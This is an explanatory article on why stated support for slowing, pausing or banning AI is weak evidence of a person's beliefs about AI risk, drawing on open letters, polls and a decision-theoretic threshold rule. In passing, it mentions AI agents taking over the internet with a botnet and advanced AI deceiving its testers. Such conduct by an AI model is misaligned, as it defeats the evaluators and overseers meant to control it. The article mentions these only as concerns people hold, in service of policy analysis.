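# Inferring beliefs about AI risk from stated views on AI slowdown and regulation

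## What the inference is and the terms it needs

People often infer what someone believes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from that person's views on slowing or regulating it. For example, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi and the software engineer James Koppel both signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Someone who knows only that both men said AI should slow down may well conclude that both expect a catastrophe soon.

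That would be wrong about Vardi and a guess about Koppel. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers and got 37 responses. Vardi told them that "Doomsday is not upon us" and would not say whether it was coming. His worries included phishing, "cognitive" and "economic" polarization, and people whom automation has left without work, and he disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Koppel does worry most about extinction, but his argument doesn't require it to be likely. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind.

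The listener infers that the person wants AI slowed because of some danger, that the danger is a catastrophe, that the person thinks the catastrophe likely, and that the person thinks it near. Each of these four inferences depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the listener has an 80% chance of being right at each step, given that the earlier steps are right. The chance of being right about all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With Vardi, the listener goes wrong at the second step, the kind of danger. With Koppel, the listener gets the danger right but can't tell how likely he thinks it is, since a man who refuses a 1% risk would sign whether he thought the real figure was 2% or 60%.

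The habit persists because positions are public and easy to collect, while few people state their beliefs as numbers. Asking for numbers does not always help. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists one survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another in which the median was 15%, and attributes the difference to how the questions were framed.

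So reporters, pollsters, campaigners and researchers infer beliefs about AI risk from stated policy views. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) lists technology executives for and against a coordinated slowdown, and describes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and an opponent, as having a more optimistic vision of AI. His opposition to a slowdown doesn't establish that, though it may well be true. Researchers at the Sentience Institute, which polls Americans about AI, described the pause letter as the work of "over 33,700 experts" concerned about the pace of development, although any visitor to the letter's web page can add a name. They also made the reverse inference, from beliefs to policy views, when they predicted that a public which expects advanced AI soon will support more laws about it. Struckman and Kupiec complained that commentators had put most signers into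 a generic "letter supporter" category, and sorted their own respondents by the harms they feared.

### Positions, beliefs and P(doom)

A position is what a person says should be done about AI, such as passing a law or halting a kind of research. "Congress should require safety tests" is a position. A belief is what a person thinks is or will be true, whether or not they like it, such as "An untested model will help someone make a biological weapon before 2030." A person can hold that belief and still think safety tests would be useless.

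People with similar beliefs can therefore end up on opposite sides. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, agreed with all its observations and most of its concerns, yet felt "in strong opposition to it". People with different beliefs can also end up on the same side. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is very worried that AI could kill everyone, founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety and invited the mathematician Timothy Gowers onto its advisory panel. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explained that he accepted without being as concerned as Tsimerman, because he did not know how worried he ought to be. It would therefore be wrong to infer from panel membership alone that someone believes in doom.

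Besides the probability of disaster, the beliefs that matter most here are timelines and threat models. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level needs to be defined. In 2023 the Sentience Institute asked Americans when "artificial general intelligence", "human-level" AI and "superintelligence" would exist, without defining any of them, and the median answers were two, five and five years. A threat model is an account of how AI would cause serious harm, including who or what would do it and by what steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave both when he worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

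P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term became familiar to newspaper readers in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Such a figure means little without its time frame and definition of doom, which are easily lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post and then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. Ronacher cited 10–25% for Amodei, but as the probability of "something bad happening", which need not mean extinction.

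Shendruk's main complaint is that such numbers aren't based on data, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise mocks making up a number. This is a serious objection to using P(doom) to forecast the future, but a much weaker one to using it to learn what someone thinks. For example, Hubinger's 10% may be good evidence of what Hubinger believes even if it is poor evidence about AI.

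### Regulation, slowdown, pause and ban

Regulation means binding rules on how companies build, test or sell AI, and it doesn't necessarily slow development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Amodei's essay came out, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models (the most capable at the time) and let the government block unsafe ones.

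A slowdown is any measure meant to reduce the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Amodei, for example, proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that it is. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training".

A pause is a halt to some kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The signers of the March 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. They said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general".

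A ban is a prohibition, with no planned end, on some kind of AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, in a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill also includes a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department sets safety rules, and after that a requirement of federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A person who "backs the Sanders bill" might care mainly about the ban, the pause or the approval requirement.

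Pauses and bans are also slowdowns, so "slow AI down" can cover anything from giving evaluators access to offices to the prison terms of up to 20 years in the Sanders bill. Journalists also confuse the terms, as when Fortune (2023) called the six-month pause a six-month ban. The difference matters for the inference because a person needs to be much less alarmed to support a testing law than to support a permanent ban.

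### The main threat models

Five threat models come up again and again in arguments for these policies, and one person may hold several.

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue ends that their makers did not intend, and people can no longer stop them.
- Misuse: people use AI to do deliberate harm, for example through cyberattacks or bioterrorism.
- Concentration of power: AI gives a government or a company so much power that nobody else can check it, a danger that Amodei, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), saw in authoritarian states and in AI companies themselves.
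- Job loss: AI takes over work faster than people can find other work, which leaves them without income and perhaps makes whole societies unstable.
- Present harms: AI systems already in use do damage now, through discrimination, misinformation, pollution or weapons.

P(doom) mostly measures worry about loss of control and the worst cases of misuse. Someone whose concern is jobs could put P(doom) near zero and still support a pause more strongly than Hubinger does. Some critics of AI even see the doom scenarios as a distraction. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI war machines while executives get rich.

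### The public statements that made the habit common

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, dated its pause letter 22 March 2023. The letter supports its policy with several reasons, posed as questions about whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilization, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. A reader could sign for any one of these reasons.

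The organizers knew that many had. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, they said that not all signers fully agreed with them, and that apart from the experts and heads of AI organizations they had consulted, signers had learned of the letter only when asked to sign. To a reader who still thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans at almost any task) was hype, they replied, "That's OK". Struckman and Kupiec found much the same among signers. Most of their respondents did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The sample is small and leans toward people willing to talk to students, so it can't be used to estimate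 the share of all signers who feared extinction, but it does show that people could sign without fearing it.

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signers declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement expresses a priority, but it proposes no law or halt and gives no date or probability. It comes closer to a belief than the pause letter does, since a person who thought the risk was zero would have little reason to sign. Signing still doesn't show how large the signer thinks the risk is. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the signers had only listed both as priorities.

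Amodei's record shows that a person can consider AI risk a priority without supporting a particular policy to reduce it. He signed the extinction statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yet in his 2026 essay he wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. Readers would have been wrong to infer support for the pause from his signature, or a lack of worry from his not backing the pause.

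The Future of Life Institute published another statement on 22 October 2025, this time on superintelligence, here meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers called for a prohibition on developing it that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 134,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Law called it a "ban" in the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Strictly speaking, the prohibition is a pause because it has conditions for ending, though it could last a very long time.

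The signers' reasons varied as much as their politics; they included both the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes, among others, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on misalignment and malicious use, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Russell mentioned a chance of extinction, but attributed that estimate to the developers themselves.

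Within nine hours of Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). AI company employees backed the Sanders bill later that month, and two gave reasons that would be hard to guess from their support alone. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and gave no odds. Inferring beliefs from endorsements like these requires asking how much a position reveals about them, when it misleads, and how else to learn them.

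## Record exactly what the person has endorsed

In September 2026, CBS News and Quinnipiac University each asked Americans what AI companies should do about the pace of their work. The CBS News poll, conducted with YouGov, found that 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac started polling eight days later and found 77%. A newspaper could report either number as the share of Americans who support a slowdown, although they differ by 22 percentage points. Anyone inferring beliefs from that support first needs to know what people endorsed.

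*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared these two polls with three others from the same year, by The Economist (also with YouGov), AP-NORC and Fox News.

| Poll and dates | What it asked | Sample and margin of error | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 24–27 | What U.S. companies should do about developing "powerful AI systems" | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Stop until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down until then 47%, keep current pace 14%, move faster 5%, don't know 4% |
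| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1%, don't know 7% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28 | Whether AI technology in the U.S. is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
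| Fox News, Jan. 23–26 | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. is moving too quickly, too slowly or about right | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6%, don't know 1% |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 16–18 | What U.S. companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep current pace 37%, speed up 7% |

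Only Quinnipiac and CBS News asked what anyone should do. The other three asked whether the pace is too fast, and answering yes doesn't endorse any particular action. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose every proposed law, perhaps because they expect Chinese companies to carry on regardless. Fox News also asked about the use of AI, so a teacher fed up with homework written by chatbots could answer "too quickly" without having any view on whether companies should train new models.

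People can also support a pause without complaining about the pace of AI development. In 2023 the Sentience Institute found that 49% of Americans said AI development was too fast, but 69% supported a six-month pause and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. At least 20% therefore supported a pause without saying that development was too fast.

Others would accept a slowdown but don't ask for one. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", nine points more than chose slowing or stopping in the same poll. "Go slow" can also just mean "take care". Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like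 China. A voter could give that answer and be content with the current pace, provided companies ran more tests.

### Wording, sampling and timing

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls allow the most direct comparison of these, because both offered the same four options, from stopping to speeding up. Similar shares chose slowing down, 43% in the CBS News poll and 47% in Quinnipiac's. But only 12% chose "stop" in the CBS News poll, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's, while 37% and 14% respectively chose "current pace". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) ran under a headline saying that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", which Quinnipiac's results support less well.

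The wording gives good reasons to expect such a gap. Taken literally, the CBS News option would end all AI research and development, including work on reading medical scans. Quinnipiac's option covers only powerful systems, and only "until their safety can be evaluated". Someone who would never vote to end AI research might still vote to delay a few products for testing. Quinnipiac's phrase also gives respondents a reason to choose the two cautious options, while the options to keep the current pace or go faster came with no matching reason. The phrase also suggests that nobody can evaluate the safety of these systems yet, which some respondents may not have considered before.

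The 18-point gap at "stop" is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points.

That margin covers only random sampling error, though, and the two pollsters may also reach different kinds of people. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. CBS News (2026) described weighting an earlier YouGov sample to match the country on gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, but weighting can't correct for every difference between panel members and other people. Quinnipiac noted answers that respondents volunteered, a sign that they were talking to an interviewer, and people sometimes answer an interviewer differently than they answer an online survey.

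AP-NORC's poll gives a rough idea of how much the panel matters. It used a probability-based panel, which the pollster recruits by random selection (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that poll, 64% said "too fast", against 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll a week later. If the panels explain those seven points, YouGov's panel is the more worried one, and a random sample would have given CBS News a number even further from Quinnipiac's. YouGov's results also varied with the question. In its poll for The Economist, 71% said "too quickly", but only 55% chose slowing or stopping in its poll for CBS News less than three weeks before.

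Timing is harder to rule out. Both polls came after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but more news followed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken between the two, on September 18–21. However, Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March.

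A difference in the answer options can also look like a change in opinion. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said AI was moving too fast, and three weeks later YouGov (2026) found that 65% did. But the three answers in the first poll add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", while those in the second add up to 88%. Among people who gave one of the three answers, the later share was 65/88, or 74%, so the view may not have become less common. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is hard to compare with AP-NORC's poll for the same reason. Its 63% from February is close to AP-NORC's 64% from September, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, and AP-NORC reported no such group.

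Wording probably accounts for most of the gap between the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls, though nobody can say exactly how much because neither pollster tried both wordings on one sample. Rising concern might account for a few points, and different samples for a few more.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to such a test, since it varied the alternatives within one survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. A ban on AI systems more powerful than today's won 63% when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. An identically worded ban on local data centers won 57% against data centers with no AI rules and 38% against data centers with guardrails. Differences in timing or panel can't explain these swings. Most of the voters who chose the AI ban over no regulation would rather have standards, so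 a headline saying that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would be accurate but would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of alarm.

### Leading questions and the habit of agreeing

Some people agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% of people said yes when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% said yes when asked instead whether they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, which could not happen if everyone had answered by conviction.

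A simple model gives a rough size for the bias. Let *a* be the share of people who say yes to either version, and let *s* be the share of everyone else who really support the regulation. If everyone else has an opinion, then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s* = 0.71

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) = 0.37

Adding the two equations gives 1 + *a* = 1.08, so *a* is 8% and *s* is about 68%. A majority therefore does support regulation. But about one in nine of the 71% who said they supported it (8 out of 71) would also have said they opposed it, so we can't infer anything about their views on AI from their yes. If a tenth of the other people had no opinion and said yes to neither version, *a* doubles to about 16% and *s* falls to about 65%.

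So an "agree" deserves less weight than a choice between two stated options, where neither answer is a yes. The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures, 82% to 86%, from three statements that voters could agree or disagree with, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. When it asked voters to choose between stronger and lighter oversight, 62% to 78% chose the stronger option. The questions covered different subjects, so the bias toward agreeing may not explain the whole difference.

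Respondents may also guess which answer a pollster hopes for. This worried Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that polled Americans in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. YouGov had tried three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, and found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed. One version mentioned more than 1,000 signers. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. The counterargument alone is probably not the reason, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing argument and still got 60% support. The same Rethink Priorities poll found 70% in favor of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, so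 at least 19% of respondents wanted a regulator but did not support a pause.

### Different pauses suit different beliefs

Even people who study the subject can mean different things by "pause". In 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, debated pausing AI. All of them thought AI was dangerous, and several had signed the pause letter, but none would defend a simple six-month pause. They disagreed about when a pause should start and what should end it.

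A conditional pause starts only when an AI system reaches a set level of danger in standard tests. For example, a company might have to stop improving a model that can complete, without help, most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. The company could resume once it showed that the model would not cause harm. Someone might support this policy because they think that dangerous systems are still some way off, that tests will catch them in time, and that safety researchers learn most from powerful models. But someone who thinks the danger will never come might also support it, because they expect the pause never to start. Support for a conditional pause is therefore weak evidence that a person is alarmed about AI.

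An unconditional temporary pause starts now, whatever the tests find, and ends after a fixed time or when new rules are ready. The pause letter called for this kind. It appeals to people who think the danger is close, or that governments need years to agree on rules and should start early. Its opponents in the debate pointed out that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended, and that less careful companies or countries could catch up. A person who finds those objections convincing will oppose this kind of pause, however worried they are about AI.

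Some contributors wanted the pause to start at the last moment before AI becomes dangerous and to last no longer than the lead over the nearest rival. If China were two years behind, American companies could stop for just under two years. A person who favors this has to believe that somebody will recognize that moment and know the size of the lead.

An indefinite pause makes most sense to someone who expects advanced AI to deceive its testers, or to be dangerous even inside the test laboratory, because such a person can't rely on tests to show when to stop. The supporter must also believe that governments could sustain the pause. As chips and training methods improve, people could build a dangerous system with smaller, cheaper computers, so a lasting pause would need ever tighter limits on computing, or limits on the research itself. Several contributors who feared AI also feared that kind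 of enforcement.

Many polls don't make clear which pause they mean. The "stop" option in Quinnipiac's poll starts immediately and lasts until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Respondents would choose the same option whether they thought evaluation would take a month or 30 years. Other pollsters set a stricter condition for ending the pause. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, which might never happen. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of the sample must therefore have supported both, even though companies can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Those people were probably expressing general caution rather than choosing a policy.

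### A form for recording a position

You can avoid reading too much into a position by recording the person's exact words, the date and any alternatives on offer, and then answering six questions.

- What does the measure restrict? It could be all AI research, the training of the most powerful models, their sale, or the building of data centers.
- What triggers it? It may start at once, or only after a test result or some other event.
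- How long does it last? Write down the end date or the condition for ending it, and who decides whether companies have met that condition.
- Who enforces it? CBS News and Quinnipiac asked only what companies should do, so a supporter may want a voluntary slowdown and no law.
- Does it depend on other countries? A person may support a pause only if China joins. None of the five 2026 questions mentioned this.
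- How strongly does the person hold it? Note whether they would keep the position if it cost them something or if a milder measure were available.

An answer should stay blank if the person hasn't given one. The form works equally well for company leaders, whose endorsements can be vague on several of these points.

A careless reader might record both of the following statements as "wants to pause AI". In the first, which Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted, a speaker said that "we need a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction". In the second, a voter agreed in the AI Policy Institute's poll that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it.

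| | Speaker in Common Dreams | Voter in the AI Policy Institute's poll |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Developing AI models and building data centers | Building AI smarter than humans |
| What triggers it | Apparently nothing further; it starts now | A company getting close to building such AI |
| How long it lasts | Blank | Until companies can demonstrate control |
| Who enforces it | The federal government | Blank |
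| Whether it depends on other countries | Blank | Blank |
| How strongly held | Publicly called it a need | One "agree", with no alternative on offer |

The speaker's pause would stop work at every AI company tomorrow. How much the voter agreed to stop depends on when they expect AI smarter than humans. A voter who thinks it is 30 years away would expect the rule to restrict almost nothing today, so agreeing to it is easy. A voter who thinks it is a year away would expect the rule to halt the leading companies soon. The poll doesn't show which timeline the voter had in mind.

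The same Common Dreams article quotes the view that "even a 5% chance" of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon is too great. This is a reason for the position, so it should stay off the form. Otherwise, the recorder may be tempted to fill the blanks with what a person who gives that reason would presumably want, and then treat the completed form as evidence of what that person believes.

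## Work out which beliefs would justify the position

Someone who supports a pause because "even a 5% chance" of disaster is too great must also believe that a pause would lower that chance by enough to outweigh the pause's drawbacks. The danger would not justify a pause that left the chance at 5% or raised it to 8%.

### A rule for when support makes sense

The rule uses five quantities:

- *p* is the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues at its current pace.
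- *k* is the fraction of that probability that the slowdown would remove.
- *q* is the probability of catastrophe that the slowdown would add, for example by setting off a war over cheating.
- *L* is the loss from a catastrophe.
- *C* is the slowdown's other costs, such as medicines that arrive later, minus its other benefits. It has the same units as *L*.

Without the slowdown, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability of catastrophe becomes *p*(1 − *k*) + *q*, so the expected loss is [*p*(1 − *k*) + *q*]*L* + *C*. Supporting the slowdown is rational when this is the smaller of the two, which means that *pkL* must exceed *qL* + *C*. Dividing both sides by *kL* gives

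*p* > (*C*/*L* + *q*)/*k*

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which this person would support this slowdown. It depends heavily on what the person expects the slowdown to do:

| What the person expects | *C*/*L* | *q* | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slowdown removes half the risk | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 6% |
| It removes a tenth of the risk | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 30% |
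| It removes a tenth and adds ten percentage points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 110% |
| It removes half and is welcome for other reasons | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −2% |

Someone with a threshold of 110% would oppose the slowdown even if they were certain of catastrophe, because they think it would add as much risk as it removed and have other downsides. Someone with a threshold below zero would support it even if they thought catastrophe was impossible. For example, they might want to protect jobs and so count slower progress as a benefit, which makes *C* negative.

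A position therefore puts a bound on *p* only if the other terms are known; otherwise, it is consistent with almost any *p*. For a voter who holds the views in the top row, support means that *p* is above 6%, and opposition means that it is below.

### What a slowdown costs

*C* can be very large for a person who expects great benefits from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and cures aging. The average person would lose 1,400 years in a catastrophe and 1,360 under a permanent ban, so *C*/*L* is 1,360/1,400. If the ban removes all the risk and adds none, the threshold is 97%. If successful AI would add only 20 years of life, the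 threshold falls to 20/60, or 33%.

The threshold is much lower for a person who also cares about future generations. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would do them little harm, so *C*/*L* is close to zero and the threshold is not much more than *q*/*k*. Two people could therefore agree that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, while one wants a ban and the other wants to continue development.

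A delay gives up much less than a ban, because it only postpones the benefits of AI. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or a little under 1% of the world's population. Someone who thinks AI would save nearly all of them, and who counts only people alive today, might therefore put *C*/*L* at about 0.01 for a one-year delay, the figure in the first three rows of the table. So "AI will cure cancer" is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a short pause.

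Bostrom argues that old and sick people have more to lose from waiting, since they may die before the benefits arrive. An 80-year-old could therefore reasonably oppose a delay that a 20-year-old with the same *p* supports. Bostrom adds that people's stated views need not follow their self-interest, and the 80-year-old may be thinking of a grandchild.

### How much risk a slowdown removes or adds

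The benefit of waiting depends on how fast safety research progresses. In Bostrom's model, very slow progress favors an early launch because waiting removes little risk, and very fast progress favors one because a short wait is enough. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless and someone who thinks it is nearly finished may therefore both oppose a long pause.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so for many settings of his model it is best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who accepts this would oppose a pause today and support one later, without any change in *p*. Amodei's remark that a pause made little sense in 2023 was also about *k*.

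Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, and they affect different terms of the rule. If the work moves to less careful countries, *k* is smaller. If AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, *q* is larger. A recession, or a surveillance apparatus built to enforce the pause, adds to *C*. A person who objects that "China will just carry on" and one who objects to surveillance may agree about *p* but disagree about almost everything else.

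The blogger Scott Alexander estimates *q* in *My AI Opinions*. He guesses that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. The total is about 15%, and his P(doom) is 20%. If nothing else mattered, the pause would have to remove at least 0.15/0.20, or three-quarters, of the risk from AI to be worthwhile. A five-year pause with the same yearly risk would add 2.5% and would need to remove only an eighth. Alexander considers pauses of about five years an easy choice. He thinks the 30-year pause is probably worthwhile too, partly because it might make lesser disasters such as dictatorship less likely, and partly because it might end early.

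People also have to guess what kind of pause they would get. Alexander gives only a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States wanted them today. He worries that some activism could lead to a badly designed one that makes things worse. A person who imagines the good version when a pollster says "pause" will have a much lower threshold for supporting it than one who imagines the bad version.

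*q* can also depend on *p*. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a scenario called *AI 2040* that recommends a deal in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would halt progress in AI software while both countries kept adding computing power, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and as little as a day if it collapsed in 2040.

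Forethought points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, but a lot to someone who puts it at 10%. Suppose both expect the deal to remove all the risk if it holds, but give it a 20% chance of collapsing. If the person who started at 10% thinks a collapse would raise the chance of extinction to 60%, their total risk with the deal is 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, so the deal makes things worse. For the person who started at 99%, the total would be at most 20% even if a collapse meant certain extinction, so they should welcome the deal. An opponent of this deal may still want another kind of slowdown. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to the plan, but leans toward limiting computing power and letting software improve slowly.

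### Short timelines can cut both ways

A slowdown can prevent a catastrophe only if it starts in time. If a law would take two years to take effect, its supporter should multiply *k* by the chance that dangerous AI is more than two years away.

Suppose Ana thinks dangerous AI has an 80% chance of arriving within two years, while Ben puts that chance at 5%. Ana's *p* is 20% and Ben's is 10%. They agree that a law would halve the risk if it came in time, that *C*/*L* is 0.01, and that *q* is 0.02. Ana's *k* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

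Now suppose somebody proposes an immediate two-year halt. It would cost twice as much as the law (*C*/*L* is 0.02), and *q* is the same. It would halve the risk if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during those two years, and do nothing if not. That makes *k* 0.4 for Ana and 0.025 for Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that dangerous AI arrives within two years | 80% | 5% |
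| Threshold for the law | 30%, so she opposes it | 6.3%, so he supports it |
| Threshold for the emergency halt | 10%, so she supports it | 160%, so he opposes it |

Ana is twice as worried as Ben, but a poll about the law would count her as an opponent and him as a supporter.

This result depends on a late law costing as much as a timely one. If a late law cost nothing and added no risk, *C* and *q* would shrink along with *k*, and Ana's threshold would stay at 6%. Real laws probably fall in between, since companies have to comply with a late law too. The calculation also depends on AI that arrives early being no more dangerous than AI that arrives late. If Ana thinks rushed development would be more dangerous, most of her 20% falls in the next two years, and the law would help even less.

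It also matters which event a timeline is about. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If the danger starts with such AI, a treaty that took until 2034 would lose half its *k*, which would raise a 6% threshold to 12%. But Alexander separately estimates when people will no longer be able to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is an even chance that this point will come more than ten years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If that is the deadline, the treaty has a much better chance of being in time.

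People with short timelines can also support drastic action. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that superintelligence is probably a few years away. He wants the US and China to agree to slow down, with checks that both sides are complying. That makes sense if the two governments can still act in time. Someone with the same timeline who thinks the governments can't would have a *k* near zero, and might not support any slowdown.

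### Why choices alone can't reveal beliefs

The rule has one outcome, support or opposition, but several unknowns, so several combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. Economists call this an identification problem. It arises even when people choose between simple bets.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In his framework, a person chooses between acts whose results depend on facts they are unsure of, such as whether it will rain. Savage proved that if the choices are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility (a measure of how good a result is for them) to every result, and picked the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities seem to follow from the choices. If you would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it is sunny,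 you presumably think rain is more likely.

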